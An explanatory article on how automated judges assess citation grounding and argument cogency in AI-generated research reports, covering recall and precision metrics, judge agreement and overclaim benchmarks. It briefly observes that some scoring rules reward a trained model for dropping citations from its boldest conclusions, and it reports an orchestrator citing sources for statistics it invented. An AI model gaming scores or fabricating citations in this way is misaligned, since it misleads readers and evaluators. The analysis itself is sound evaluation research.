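# Automated assessment of argument validity and evidential grounding in generated text

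## What is the difference between a well-sourced claim and a valid argument?

Automated assessment of generated text is the use of software to judge writing that other software has produced. Both are now usually language models, which are programs that have learned from a very large body of text to predict how a passage continues. A language model answers a question by repeatedly predicting the next word or fragment of a word. This process doesn't require it to look anything up, so developers often add retrieval, which searches the web or a document collection and gives the model the results along with its task. A model that has searched and read many sources in this way can write a long cited document, or deep research report. Careful human checking of such reports is slow and expensive, so researchers and developers pass much of it to an automated judge, a language model that scores, compares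 or criticises text.

A person or program assessing a generated report needs to check whether each statement matches its cited source and whether the conclusions follow from the statements. These checks are easy to confuse, but a report can do well on the first and badly on the second. Zhao, Huan and colleagues (2026) point out in *ReportLogic* that a report may contain accurate statistics and read smoothly while its central claims lack adequate support, so that a reader cannot work out how the conclusion was reached.

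### Claims, sources and truth

A claim is a statement in a text that something could support or refute, and evidence is whatever the writer offers to support it. A claim is grounded in a source when the source supports the claim as worded. For example, a trial in which a drug helped some patients over sixty does not ground the claim "the drug helps patients". *Beyond Single-shot Writing* (2026), a study of how deep research systems revise their reports, checks grounding in two steps. One model extracts the claims, and a judge then labels each one supported, contradicted or insufficient, based on the content of the cited page.

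Citing a real source is not enough to ground a claim. *LegalCiteTrust* (2026), a benchmark (a standard set of test cases) for Chinese legal research reports, describes a report that cited a genuine appellate judgment about a family property arrangement. The report said the court had treated the arrangement as a gift contract, but this was one party's argument, which the court had rejected. Anyone who checked only that the case existed and concerned family property would have missed the error.

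Grounding does not guarantee truth either, because a sentence that faithfully repeats a wrong source is also wrong. *On-Device Deep Research at 4B* (2026), which tests a small research agent, states that its faithfulness scores measure support by the cited source, not correctness as a person would judge it. A claim can also be true but ungrounded, such as "water boils at a lower temperature on a mountain" with a citation to a history of Peruvian railways that never mentions boiling.

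### Validity, soundness and cogency

So far this concerns single claims. An argument has premises and a conclusion, and the terms for judging it come from logic. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Validity and Soundness* defines a valid argument as one whose form makes it impossible for the premises to be true and the conclusion false. The premises need not actually be true. If all toasters are made of gold, and everything made of gold is a time-travel device, then all toasters are time-travel devices; that is valid. A sound argument, in the logician's sense, is valid and also has true premises, so its conclusion must be true. (Peer reviewers use "sound" more loosely, for a paper whose methods, results and conclusions hold together.)

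An invalid argument can still have a true conclusion. For example, "all popes reside at the Vatican, John Paul II resided there, so he was a pope" contains only true statements, but it has the same invalid form as "basketballs are round, the Earth is round, so the Earth is a basketball". The first argument seems better only because we already believe its conclusion, an effect psychologists call belief bias.

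Grounding is independent of both truth and validity. Suppose a novelty catalogue asserted both of the toaster premises. A writer could cite the catalogue for each, and the argument would be valid and its premises fully grounded, but its conclusion would still be false. The pope argument could have a flawless citation for each premise and still be invalid.

Most arguments in research reports go from samples to populations, or from a pattern to its most likely explanation, and do not aim at validity. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informal Logic* gives the example of a murder suspect. A witness says that he pulled the trigger, the bullet came from his gun, and he had written an e-mail threatening the victim. He might still be innocent, so the argument for his guilt is not valid, but it would be odd to call it a bad one. It is cogent, which means that its premises are acceptable,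 relevant to the conclusion, and sufficient to warrant accepting the conclusion as likely or plausible. Cogency does not guarantee truth (the suspect may have been framed), and it does not require citations. An argument can also be valid without being cogent, as in "The policy worked, therefore the policy worked", which gives no reason to believe that the policy worked.

### The step between evidence and conclusion

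Sufficiency is the hard part of that standard, and the philosopher Stephen Toulmin proposed a way to analyze it in *The Uses of Argument* (1958). *Toulmin's Warrants* (Hitchcock, 2002) presents his scheme as answers to a challenger. Suppose someone asserts that Harry is a British subject, which is the claim. Asked what supports it, the speaker answers that Harry was born in Bermuda. These are the grounds. Asked how the grounds support the claim, the speaker cites the rule that a man born in Bermuda is generally a British subject, which is the warrant. "Generally" is a qualifier because it limits the strength of the step from grounds to claim. The exceptions (neither parent was British, or Harry has changed his nationality) are the conditions of rebuttal. Toulmin also includes backing, which is the support for the warrant itself, in this case the British Nationality Acts.

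Citations in a report mostly support the grounds, which are the evidence offered for a claim. The warrant, which is the reasoning that connects the evidence to the claim, tends to go unstated. When it does, a check that compares sentences with sources can't assess it.

Hitchcock treats a warrant as a general rule and objects to treating it as a missing premise, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy more or less does. I think the objection matters for assessment. Any argument can be made valid by adding the premise "if all that is true, then so is the conclusion", but this only moves the doubt into the added premise. A general rule can be tested against other cases. A rule about people born in Bermuda, for example, applies to Jane and Sarah as well as Harry. There may also be no single right answer to what the writer left out. The argument that marijuana should be legal because it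 is no more dangerous than alcohol, which is legal, might rely on a rule about anything no more dangerous than alcohol, or about anything no more dangerous than some legal thing. Hitchcock asks whether any rule that would license the step is established, so an assessor doesn't have to guess which rule the writer had in mind.

He also tried the distinction on 50 arguments drawn at random from books in a university library, and could easily tell grounds from warrant in 49 of them. He was one philosopher applying a distinction he favours, so the result doesn't show whether two readers would identify the same warrants.

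### An invented example

The following passage and its three sources are invented.

1. Forty schools banned phones [A].
2. Their mean maths score rose from 61 to 64 [B].
3. Pupils reported fewer distractions [C].
4. The ban therefore raised scores [B].

Source A lists the schools, B gives their mean score before and after the ban, and C is a survey of their pupils. Sentences 1 to 3 are grounded, but sentence 4 is not. B covers the right schools, subject and years. However, it does not compare these schools with any others, so it gives no evidence of what would have happened without the ban. Sentence 4 is an overclaim, a claim stronger than its evidence allows, because it asserts a cause when B reports only a change over time. A simple count would find three of the four citations supported, even though the unsupported sentence is the main reason to read the passage.

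The four sentences do not form a valid argument, because the first three could be true and the fourth false, for example if that year's exam was easier. This is a minor flaw, since few arguments about school policy are valid. The more serious problem is that the argument is not cogent. Its premises are acceptable, and they are relevant because a fall in scores would have counted against the ban and fewer distractions suggest how a ban might work. But they are not sufficient to support the conclusion.

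The missing warrant is roughly that when scores rise after schools ban phones, we can generally assume the ban raised them, unless they would have risen anyway. The passage gives no evidence about whether they would have. Scores over the same period from similar schools that kept phones would provide some. If their mean also went from 61 to 64, the ban seems to have added nothing. If it went from 61 to 63, the ban's apparent effect is one point, and if it stayed at 61, three. Even then, schools that choose to ban phones may differ from the rest in other ways (a new head teacher, perhaps), so assigning the ban to schools at random would give better evidence. A second survey about distraction would not help much. The writer could also claim only that scores rose after the ban, which needs no warrant because B supports it directly.

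Changing or removing the citation in sentence 4 can improve the passage's grounding score without strengthening its argument. If the sentence cited a newspaper column, D, which asserts that the ban raised scores, it would be grounded, but the case for it would be no stronger unless the columnist had a comparison that B lacks. If the sentence had no citation, the passage would get a perfect score on a measure that counts only cited claims, as one of the two in *Beyond Single-shot Writing* does.

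### Testing the judge: agreement with people

Researchers have two main ways to test whether an automated judge would catch sentence 4. The more common is to have people and the judge assess the same texts and see how often their verdicts match.

Raw agreement flatters, because two raters who answered at random would sometimes match. Cohen's kappa corrects for this. With Po for the observed agreement and Pe for the agreement expected by chance,

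κ = (Po − Pe) / (1 − Pe).

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means no better than chance, and a negative value means worse than chance. *Measuring Agreement in Diagnostics* (Vanbelle, Engelhart and Blix, 2025) gives an example in which two obstetricians each classify 20 fetal heart traces as normal or abnormal. They agree on 17, so observed agreement (Po) is 0.85. One calls 30% of the traces abnormal and the other 45%, so the agreement expected by chance is 0.30 × 0.45 + 0.70 × 0.55 = 0.52. Kappa is then (0.85 − 0.52) / (1 − 0.52), or about 0.69. Fleiss' kappa extends the measure to more than two raters, and *Measuring agreement among several raters classifying subjects* (Moons and Vandervieren, 2025) derives it from the share of agreeing pairs.

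Correcting for chance agreement matters most when one answer is rare, as faulty arguments may well be in a given set of texts. Suppose a human reader finds 5 faulty arguments in 100, and a judge approves all 100. They agree on 95% of the arguments, but chance agreement is also 95%, so kappa is zero. That score seems right, because the judge caught none of the faulty arguments.

Real figures show the same pattern, though less dramatically. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026), a review of medical uses, includes a study with raw agreement of 0.80 and a kappa of 0.59. Correlation has a different weakness, because a judge's scores could correlate perfectly with people's even if it marked everything too harshly, as *Judge's Verdict* (2025) notes.

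A judge's measured agreement with people also depends on which people it is compared with. The healthcare review describes a judge that agreed with at least one expert in 83% of cases but with the majority of experts in only 51%. On loosely defined qualities, people may barely agree with one another: in *STATe-of-Thoughts* (2026), pairs of human raters agreed on which of two arguments was more persuasive just 56% of the time. Persuasiveness is also different from cogency, so even perfect agreement on it would not show that a judge can assess reasoning. *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026) reports that three automated judges agreed with each other on the comprehensiveness of legal analyses far more than three human annotators did (0.41 against 0.09 on a chance-corrected scale). Each judge correlated only weakly with the human average. The study concludes that the judges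 share a pattern of their own, which may be so, but the average of three people who hardly agree is a poor standard for evaluating a judge.

Better instructions make annotators more consistent. When Zhao and colleagues asked trained annotators which of two reports had the better logic, without guidance, they agreed 70% of the time, for a kappa of 0.37. With written questions tailored to each pair of reports, agreement rose to 82% and kappa to 0.71. Kappa for the handling of warrants was 0.73, which suggests more strongly than Hitchcock's solo exercise that readers can assess the unstated step consistently.

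High agreement with careful raters is good evidence that an automated judge could replace them on similar texts, but it doesn't show which features of the text the judge's scores depend on. If the badly reasoned reports in the sample are also badly written, a judge that scores only style will still agree with the raters, but it will miss bad reasoning in a well-written report.

### Testing the judge: controlled edits

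In a controlled-edit test, the tester introduces a known flaw into a text, leaves the rest alone, and checks whether the judge's verdict changes. Dycke and Gurevych (2025), in *Automatic Reviewers Fail to Detect Faulty Reasoning in Research Papers*, built such a test for programs that review scientific papers. Some of their edits damage the reasoning, for instance by rewording a correlation as a cause, reversing the direction of a causal claim, or deleting the conditions on a finding. Others are harmless, such as switching between American and British spelling or moving tables to the end. The harmless edits serve as a baseline, because a reviewer that reacts as strongly to spelling as to a false causal claim has not detected the false claim. *Judge Reliability Harness* (2026) uses the same two kinds of edits to test judges in general. Some edits should flip the verdict, while others, such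 as new line spacing or a paraphrase, should not change it.

Results from such tests also need a baseline. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) gave a small judge model 493 pairs of responses, each with one response written to satisfy a stated criterion and one written to violate it. The judge's verdict changed in the right direction in 37.7% of pairs, in the wrong direction in 17.8%, and not at all in the rest. If a coin toss decided each verdict, the change would be right in 25% of pairs and wrong in 25%, so the model had some ability to detect whether a response met the criterion, but not much.

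The edits themselves can also be faulty. A model told to weaken an argument may only make it clumsier, or not weaken it at all, and the test would then wrongly count against the judge. *SANE* (Ludwick and Hsiao, 2026), an automated system for generating these tests, therefore checks that each type of edit fits what the judge is supposed to measure and that each edited text came out as intended. It found deficiencies in judges of professionalism and toxicity where the *Judge Reliability Harness* had found none, so a clean result on one set of edits is little evidence about flaws nobody thought to plant. Even a judge that reacts correctly to planted flaws may not do so for the flaws that writers and models produce unprompted, which may be subtler or spread over many pages.

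In the phone passage, changing 64 to 67 in sentence 2 tests whether a judge checks grounding. Changing "scores rose after the ban" to "the ban therefore raised scores" in sentence 4 does not test reasoning alone, because the sentence cites B and a judge could catch the error by comparing it with B, without considering the argument. To test only the reasoning, the tester has to drop the citation from sentence 4 in both versions and leave the other three sentences as they are.

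## How do automated checks decide whether a source supports a sentence?

Most automated checks of grounding split the text into statements, pair each statement with the passages it cites, test whether those passages support it, and average the verdicts. To test support, they use an entailment check, in which a model decides whether a passage, read by itself, supports a given statement. This procedure doesn't compare the statements with each other, so it can catch a badly drawn conclusion only if the conclusion also misreports its source. Even as a measure of grounding, the final percentage depends on several choices that people who quote it rarely mention.

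### Splitting and pairing

Sentences are the easiest units to find, but one sentence can make several claims. In *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines*, Liu, Zhang and Liang (2023) gave the example of a sentence saying cups can be made of glass or plastic, with a separate citation for each material. They scored whole sentences anyway and left finer splitting to others. FActScore, a measure Min and colleagues introduced the same year, splits a text into "atomic" facts that each make a single point and reports the share that a reference collection supports. Many newer citation checks also use a model to extract claims before checking them.

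The choice of unit affects the score. In the phone-ban passage, sources support three of the four sentences, which gives a score of 75%. If the program splits sentence 2 into "the mean was 61 before the ban" and "the mean was 64 after it", the sources support four of five claims, and the score rises to 80% even though the text is the same.

Splitting can also remove context. A checker can't assess "their mean maths score" without knowing whose score it is. Xu, Qi and colleagues (2025), in *CiteEval*, criticise earlier checks for judging sentences like "It establishes the concept of inertia" without working out what "it" refers to, and they give their model the whole response instead. In an argument, splitting can also hide which sentences are conclusions. The atomic version of sentence 4 would be "the ban raised scores", which leaves out "therefore", the only sign that the sentence was a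 conclusion.

It is hard to tell how well models split text into atomic claims because, according to *PaperTrail* (2026), no dataset lists every atomic claim in its texts. *PaperTrail*, which describes an interface linking claims in generated answers to their evidence, compared its extracted claims with those in two existing datasets. Both were incomplete, so a correct claim missing from the dataset counted as a mistake.

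To pair sentences with sources, a check has to decide whether a citation at the end of a paragraph covers the whole paragraph or just the last sentence. Liu's team used only the citations inside each sentence. *Cited but Not Verified* (Onweller, Lumer and colleagues, 2026) applies a citation to all the uncited sentences before it in the same passage, because models often cite that way. If the writer meant the citation only for the last sentence, earlier sentences can fail the check because they were paired with the wrong source. The method also works only backwards, so a concluding sentence after the last citation gets no source and is never scored.

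The checker also needs to read the source, but people do ask models to rate the citations in a text without supplying the cited documents. *The Provenance Gap in Clinical AI* (2026) did this with three judges and three sets of clinical answers. The judges were rating whether the text looked well referenced. They gave all three sets nearly the same average score for verifiability (4.34 to 4.59), and their agreement with one another was slightly worse than chance.

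### What counts as support

The usual standard comes from the "attributable to identified sources" framework, which Rashkin and colleagues designed for human annotators. Liu and colleagues apply it by counting a statement as fully supported if an ordinary listener, given the question and the rest of the answer, would accept the statement with "according to the cited webpages" in front. The listener doesn't have to believe the webpages. Sentence 4 of the phone passage fails this test because "according to B, the ban raised scores" is false.

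An automated test replaces the listener with a model. For several years this was usually a natural language inference model, a fairly small model that takes a premise and a hypothesis and estimates the probability that the first entails the second. The tester then chooses a cut-off. *On-Device Deep Research at 4B* passes a claim at a probability of 0.5 or more. Varying the cut-off from 0.3 to 0.7 changed the paper's scores but not the direction of its main comparisons between set-ups. This makes the comparisons more credible, but it is also a reason not to take any single percentage too literally.

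### Citation recall and precision

Liu and colleagues turned these verdicts into two numbers, which most later work has either adopted or argued with. Citation recall measures how completely a text is supported:

citation recall = (statements that their citations fully support) / (statements that need support)

In this version, every statement about the outside world needs support, including "The Pope is Catholic". The only exceptions are sentences such as questions to the user and the system's remarks about itself.

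Citation precision measures how many of the citations do any work. A system that cited every page on the internet after every sentence would have high recall, so precision has to penalise useless citations:

citation precision = (F + P) / N

N is the number of citations, and F is the number that fully support their statement. P is the number that support only part of their statement, counted only when the statement's citations together support all of it and no single one does. Suppose a sentence claims that cycling improves cardiovascular health and lowers cholesterol, and it cites one page on each benefit. Neither page supports the whole sentence, but together they do, so both count toward P. Papers often combine precision and recall into their harmonic mean, F1, which is high only if both are high.

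Human annotators applied these definitions to four commercial systems in early 2023, using 1,450 queries. On average, citations fully supported 51.5% of sentences, and 74.5% of citations supported their sentence. These results are now mainly of historical interest because the systems have changed a great deal and few people still check citations by hand.

ALCE, a benchmark that Gao, Yen and colleagues released in 2023, replaced the annotators with an inference model. Qian, Fan and colleagues (2024), in *On the Capacity of Citation Generation by Large Language Models*, restate its rules. Write φ(C, s) = 1 if the model finds that the passages C entail the statement s, and 0 otherwise. Then a statement s with cited passages C gets

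recall(s) = 1 if s has at least one citation and φ(C, s) = 1, and otherwise 0,

and the overall recall is the average over all statements. For precision, ALCE uses a removal test. A citation is irrelevant if it can't support the statement alone and the remaining citations support the statement just as well without it.

The removal test can reject relevant citations when sources overlap. Suppose the cycling sentence cites two pages about cardiovascular health and one about cholesterol. Removing either of the first two changes nothing, since the other covers the same point, so both count as irrelevant and precision is 1/3. Under the 2023 definition, all three would count. Qian's team changed the rule so that a citation also counts if adding it to some subset of the others completes the support for the sentence, which again gives 3/3 here. When they used their rules to rescore the same GPT-3.5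 answers to one set of explanatory questions, with the same inference model, precision rose from 24.9% to 47.2%.

They also loosened recall, because ALCE penalises a text for leaving sentences like "Next, I will answer the question from the following aspects" uncited. Their version skips an uncited statement if the retrieved passages, taken together, don't support it. This excludes transitional sentences from the score, but it also excludes uncited inventions, since the retrieved passages don't support those either.

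### Later refinements

Xu's team argue in *CiteEval* that entailment is the wrong standard. A science-fiction film script may entail a statement about inertia, but a physics book would be a better citation, and a check given only the cited passage can't detect that the physics book was also available. A citation that supports half a sentence can also get the minimum precision score even if no better source exists. *CiteEval* therefore gives the judge the question, the full answer and everything the system retrieved, and rates the citations for each statement from 1 to 5.

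*CiteEval* also tries to identify where each statement came from. Annotators traced 87% of the statements in its test data to retrieved passages and 9% to the response itself, a group that includes calculations and inferences such as "Therefore, an Oreo without the filling has 21.6 calories". *CiteEval* doesn't score this second group. That is sensible for a check on citations, because no source contains the result of a calculation the writer has just done, but it means a separate check has to assess the inferences.

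The automatic measure's scores for single statements correlated with human ratings at 0.73, compared with 0.41 for recall from an older inference model. Some of that improvement probably comes from a stronger judge, since an existing recall measure reached 0.61 with GPT-4o as the judge. Another GPT-4o measure reached only 0.45, so the instructions matter too. The human raters had also followed guidelines based on the same principles as the measure that reached 0.73, which gives it an advantage over measures built on other principles.

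Other developers aimed for cheaper checks. MiniCheck and HHEM are small verifiers, models trained only to decide whether a text supports a claim, and *On-Device Deep Research at 4B* cites them as matching large judge models on this task at a fraction of the cost. For long reports, though, developers now commonly use a general-purpose language model with written instructions, which can both extract the claims and judge them.

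### Scoring the phone passage

If the checker counts sentence 4, the passage's recall and precision are both 75%. If the writer deletes that sentence's citation and the checker skips the sentence as synthesis, both are 100%. Whether the checker skips it depends on the rule, and other outcomes are possible.

*DR Tulu* (2025) is a deep research system trained with citation scores as a reward. A cited claim scores 1 for full support, 0.5 for partial support and 0 for none. A claim without a citation scores 1 if a judge decides it didn't need one. The table applies four of these rules to the passage, assuming the checkers make no mistakes.

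| Rule | Recall if sentence 4 cites B | Recall if sentence 4 cites nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | 75% | 75% |
| Qian and colleagues, looser version | 75% | 100% |
| *DR Tulu* | 87.5% if the judge calls B partial support, otherwise 75% | 100% if the judge thinks it needs no citation, otherwise 75% |
| Xu and colleagues (ratings, not recall) | Unscored if classed as reasoning | Unscored if classed as reasoning |

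Under two of these rules, deleting a citation can raise the score. A model trained on such a score may learn to leave its boldest conclusions uncited.

The average also weights every statement equally, so sentence 4 accounts for only a quarter of the score. If the writer adds ten well-cited sentences of background about the schools (their locations, their sizes, the dates of their bans), recall rises from 3/4 to 13/14, or 93%, but the case for the ban is as weak as before. In a report with 200 claims, an unsupported main conclusion lowers recall by only half a percentage point.

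### When only a title is available

*AstaBench* (2025), a collection of tests for AI research assistants, includes one for cited reports on computer-science questions. According to *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* (Hwang, Naik and colleagues, 2026), the test's final score is the average of four measures, including citation recall and precision. The judge normally reads excerpts from the cited sources, but it can award half credit when a system supplies only a title, either because the system never had the text or because of copyright.

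A title can suggest that a paper is relevant, but it rarely states what the paper found. Suppose the phone passage cited its sources by title only, and B was called "Maths results in schools that banned phones". A judge could reasonably give all four sentences half credit, for a recall of 50%. Sentences 1 to 3 would each lose half a point even though their sources support them, and sentence 4 would gain half a point that it would not get if the judge could read B.

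An unsupported claim therefore scores better with a title than with an excerpt. If a system supplies excerpts for ten claims and they fully support four, its recall is 40%, but a system that made the same claims and supplied ten plausible titles could get 50%. A system whose citations are mostly good would lower its score by withholding excerpts. This could affect the rankings. *AstaBench* reports that its three best report-writing tools owe their lead to the citation scores, and Hwang's team note that the two plain language models in the comparison often return only titles, so some of the gap may reflect whether a system gives the judge excerpts. The precision score is also generous, because it gives a passage full credit for partial support. If the judge decides that B partly supports sentence 4 because it shows a rise, B gets full precision.

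*MagTrace* (2026), a study of systems that collect published findings about magnetic materials, shows that a paper with a plausible title can contradict the claim it is cited for. When a model cited papers from memory, 122 of its citations led to a real paper with an abstract, and in 21 of these (17%) the abstract contradicted the claim. With a search tool, the figure was 5% or 7%, depending on the set-up.

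### What the checks find in deep research reports

Onweller's team ran 14 models on 130 research queries. For each citation, a program tested whether the link worked, then a judge model checked whether the page was relevant to the claim and whether it supported the claim's facts. The judge answered yes or no, and "missing" or "uncertain" counted as no.

For the 11 commercial models, at least 94% of links worked and between 81% and 96% of the cited pages were relevant. Factual support was much lower, from 39% for GPT-5 Mini to 77% for Claude Opus 4.5. The three open models often failed to produce a cited report, and when they produced one, support was between 24% and 51%. The leading models have changed since, but the gap between relevance and support matters for anyone who checks citations by clicking on them, because a working page about the right subject may still not support the sentence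 that cites it.

They then varied how much searching two of the models could do, from 2 tool calls to 150. Links and relevance stayed above 92% throughout, while factual support fell:

| Maximum tool calls | GPT-5.4 | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 78.6% | 80.0% |
| 10 | 45.9% | 74.4% |
| 50 | 38.0% | 61.2% |
| 150 | 16.7% | 57.9% |

The paper reports this as a drop of about 42%, meaning 42 percentage points, the average of a 62-point fall for one model and a 22-point fall for the other. It attributes the drop to information overload, since a model with more sources to combine is more likely to attach a fact to the wrong one. That seems plausible, but the experiment doesn't rule out other explanations. A model that has read more may also make more specific claims, which are harder to support, or write longer passages for each citation, which would lower its score under the backward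 pairing rule. Whatever the cause, a report based on more searching isn't necessarily better grounded.

Hirsch, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Who is the Agent to Blame?*, examined deep research systems to find where errors enter. These systems often combine several models. Searchers summarise web pages, researchers turn the summaries into notes, and an orchestrator assembles the report. The team ran 20 prompts through each of three leading open-source systems and identified sentences in the final reports that their citations did not support. They checked each of these sentences against the material the orchestrator had received. If that material supported the sentence and the citations were intact, they moved back to the model that had written the material, and so on until they found the error or reached an original document.

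Overall citation recall was 58.7% for Nvidia's AI-Q, 28.5% for MS-Agent and 7.1% for TrajectoryKit. In AI-Q, the orchestrator introduced 84.7% of the errors in the final reports. When the team sampled each model's output separately, they found mistakes in only 31% of the orchestrator's sentences, compared with 71% of the researcher's, but much of what the researcher wrote never got into a report. Components that dealt with one document at a time were the most reliable. Only 3.8% of the snippets that AI-Q's searcher extracted from single pages were wrong.

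The three systems also made different kinds of errors, which their recall scores don't measure. About 69% of AI-Q's errors were citation problems, such as a missing reference for something that a source did support. In MS-Agent this was nearly 90%, partly because the final report sometimes cited the system's internal notes instead of the original documents. A programmer could presumably fix many of these problems. In TrajectoryKit, 95% of the errors were "hallucinations", and the orchestrator often cited sources for statistics it had invented. The study counts any sentence that the input doesn't fully support as a hallucination, so the term would also cover an overclaim or even a sensible inference by the orchestrator.

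Two small changes to AI-Q, tested on 50 queries, each raised recall from about 65% to 70%. One gave the orchestrator original snippets instead of the researcher's notes, and the other instructed it not to use information without citations. The standard errors were between 3 and 4 points, so gains of about 5 points are only weak evidence that the changes helped.

### How accurate are the checkers?

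All these percentages come from checkers that make mistakes. Hirsch's team compared their checker with human labels on 50 sentences and found the same label for 76% of them, a kappa of 0.62, which is respectable for a task with six possible labels. The human annotators' kappa with each other was 0.71.

In a larger test, published in July 2026 as *Do You Need a Frontier Model as a Citation Verifier?*, Leung, Lumer and colleagues gave eight judge models 624 pairs of claims and citations from a single long report covering 25 topics, from calculus to beekeeping. They had deliberately introduced errors into about 60% of the claims, for example by changing dates, swapping causes with effects or exaggerating numbers. Six models labelled every pair, and a person reviewed all the labels and settled the disagreements. Only 18.4% of the pairs, about 115, counted as factually supported.

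The judges rejected about 86% of the claims damaged by the subtlest edits and nearly all of those damaged by the most blatant. But they also wrongly rejected between 18% and 47% of the supported citations, depending on the judge. Their agreement with the reference labels, measured by kappa, ranged from 0.58 to 0.70. The most expensive judge cost 49 times as much as the cheapest but was not reliably better.

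The top rankings need some caution because the two leading judges were the only ones of the eight that had also helped produce the reference labels. GPT-5-mini ranked first at judging relevance and Claude Opus 4.6 at judging factual support. On the disputed cases, which a person decided, Opus's F1 for factual support was 0.67, compared with 0.75 overall, and GPT-5.4-mini led with 0.78. One artificial report is also a narrow basis for choosing a judge. The finding that judges reject many good citations is more useful because it affects how to interpret scores reported by others.

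### False alarms

Suppose a report makes 200 claims and 20 of them are unsupported. A checker catches 90% of the unsupported claims and wrongly flags 10% of the others. It correctly flags 18 claims and wrongly flags another 18 (10% of 180), so half of its 36 flags are wrong even though it is 90% accurate. Of the 164 claims it passes, only 2 are unsupported.

With the error rates that Leung's team measured, the flags become less useful. If the checker still catches 18 of the 20 but wrongly rejects 18% of supported claims, it raises about 51 flags, and roughly two thirds are false. At 47% it raises about 103, of which more than four fifths are false. An editor who has to go through them by hand may well stop reading after the first dozen. (In a text where most claims are unsupported, like the one in the July benchmark, nearly all the flags would be right. The same checker can be a nuisance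 on a good report and very helpful on a bad one.)

False alarms also lower the report's overall score. Its citations support 90% of its claims, but the first checker would pass only 82%. At the higher error rates, the figure would be about 75% or 49%. Leung's team tested their judges on the same checking procedure that Onweller's team used to find support rates of 39% to 77%, so some of the apparent failures in the Onweller study may be good citations that a strict judge rejected. Comparisons between models are safer than the percentages themselves, since all the models faced the same kind of check. False rejections alone would also not explain why support fell so steeply with more searching, unless they became more common in the longer searches.

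The figures above count all unsupported claims equally. If one of the two that the checker misses is the report's main conclusion, its scores are just as good, even though that is the error the reader most needed to know about.

### Support and use

A citation can support a claim even if the system didn't use the cited source to write it. Qian's team distinguish two ways for a system to cite. It can write the citations along with the text, with the retrieved passages as input, or it can write the text first and look for matching sources afterwards. In the second case, a model might write that water boils at a lower temperature on a mountain because it learned this in training, and then attach a physics page that supports the claim. The page still grounds the claim, and a reader can use it to check the claim.

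For a boiling point this hardly matters. For a contested claim it can matter a lot, because a program that looks for support after the fact will tend to find a source that agrees and pass over those that don't. Suppose ten studies have examined phone bans and two found a benefit. A system that began with the conclusion and then searched for a citation could attach one of the two, and an entailment check would approve. A system that read all ten before writing would have had a reason to write something else. (Some checkers search for evidence of their own instead of relying on the writer's citations, which might help here but brings other problems.)

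Repairing a report after it is written has a similar limit. *On-Device Deep Research at 4B* tested three repairs on reports by a small model: deleting claims that failed the check, rewriting them, and attaching different citations. All three raised the share of cited claims that passed by similar amounts. None improved a combined measure that also includes how many of the relevant papers the report cites. The repairs didn't add the evidence that the model had missed.

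The logs that Hirsch's team worked from come closer to showing whether a model relied on its sources. They record what each model had read before it wrote a sentence, so a tester can easily spot a citation to a page the model never opened. But a model that read a passage might have written the same sentence without it. A tester could check this by removing the passage and running the model again. If the model makes the same claim with a different citation, the first source probably had little influence on the claim.

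## Can a checker tell a sufficient source from a merely relevant one?

A source can be real and on the right subject but still too weak for the sentence that cites it. Source B in the phone passage supports "scores rose after the ban" but not "the ban raised scores", and a checker that mainly matches topics would accept both claims. Automated judges seem to mix up relevance and support. The six models that labelled citations for Leung and colleagues gave conflicting labels for relevance in 263 cases and for factual support in 115. The conflicts over relevance most often involved a source with the right topic and the wrong facts.

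### Five kinds of overclaim

*Relevant Is Not Warranted* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) introduces ForceBench, a test for this problem. It covers five kinds of overclaim, which differ in what the writer has strengthened. Each row below shows an example from the test, slightly shortened, in which the cited passage supports the first claim but not the second.

| Axis | Claim the passage supports | Overclaim |
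|---|---|---|
| Relation | Sodium valproate in pregnancy is associated with up to a 40% risk of neurodevelopmental disorders | It results in up to a 40% risk |
| Modality | Some evidence suggests men may have been more susceptible to the plague of 1361–62 | Men were more susceptible |
| Scope | In a trial, levetiracetam was not superior to phenytoin for prolonged convulsive seizures in children | The same, for patients with such seizures |
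| Time | As of 2019, New Jersey had nine casinos, all in Atlantic City | There are currently nine casinos in Atlantic City |
| Number | Ebola's R0 (the average number of people one case infects) is typically about 1.5 to 2.0 | Ebola's R0 is 2.0 |

Modality is how certain or necessary a claim makes something sound. Relation covers links such as association and causation, so sentence 4 of the phone passage is a relation overclaim.

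Some of these are closer calls than others. A literal-minded reader could accept the scope example, since the children in the trial were patients with such seizures, although most readers would take the sentence to include adults. The casino claim might still be true today, but the test concerns only whether the cited passage justifies the wording. (Wang's team call this "warrant", which is not Toulmin's use of the word.)

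### How ForceBench works

The team took passages from existing collections of cited answers and kept those with a visible limit, such as a hedge, a date or a range. For each passage, they drafted a calibrated claim, which the passage supports as worded, and a strengthened version that goes too far on one axis. Two research assistants independently reviewed all 433 drafts. They agreed on whether to keep a draft with a kappa of 0.78, but they could see suggested labels, which may have raised their agreement. After settling disagreements, the team accepted 283 pairs. They then balanced the pairs across axes and removed two in which the stronger claim introduced a new fact, leaving 198 pairs for the main results.

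The judge scores the two claims in separate requests, with the same passage each time. It passes if the calibrated claim gets the higher score. The violation rate is the share of pairs where this doesn't happen:

violation rate = (pairs where the strengthened claim scores at least as high) / (all pairs)

The margin, which the paper calls force sensitivity, is the calibrated claim's score minus the strengthened claim's score, averaged over pairs. A pair counts as a violation with a margin of zero if the judge rates both claims fully supported, refuses to answer, or gives an unreadable reply.

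Four models served as judges in May 2026: Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.5, GLM 5.1 and Qwen 3.6 Flash. With the ordinary prompt, they judged whether the passage supported the claim. "Fully supported" scored 1, "partially supported" 0.5 and anything else 0. With a strict prompt, they judged whether the claim went further than the passage justified, which scored 0 if it did and 1 if it didn't. The team also tried a strict prompt that didn't list the five axes, and one that told the judge to focus on irrelevant criteria such as fluency and citation placement.

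| Method | Violation rate | Margin |
|---|---|---|
| Word overlap with the passage | 32.8% | 0.066 |
| Hand-built word rule | 23.2% | 0.248 |
| Models, ordinary prompt | 47.2% | 0.333 |
| Models, strict prompt listing the axes | 24.5% | 0.754 |
| Models, strict prompt without the axes | 24.5% | 0.753 |
| Models, irrelevant criteria | 50.9% | 0.480 |

Listing the axes did not change the violation rate. Apparently, the prompt had to ask about the strength of the claim but did not have to list ways to exaggerate it.

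The hand-built rule starts from word overlap and subtracts points when a claim drops a limit in the passage, for instance by changing "may" to "will". Its designers wrote it with the same five axes in mind, so its good result is not very surprising. It still failed on 35.0% of the number pairs and 43.6% of the time pairs.

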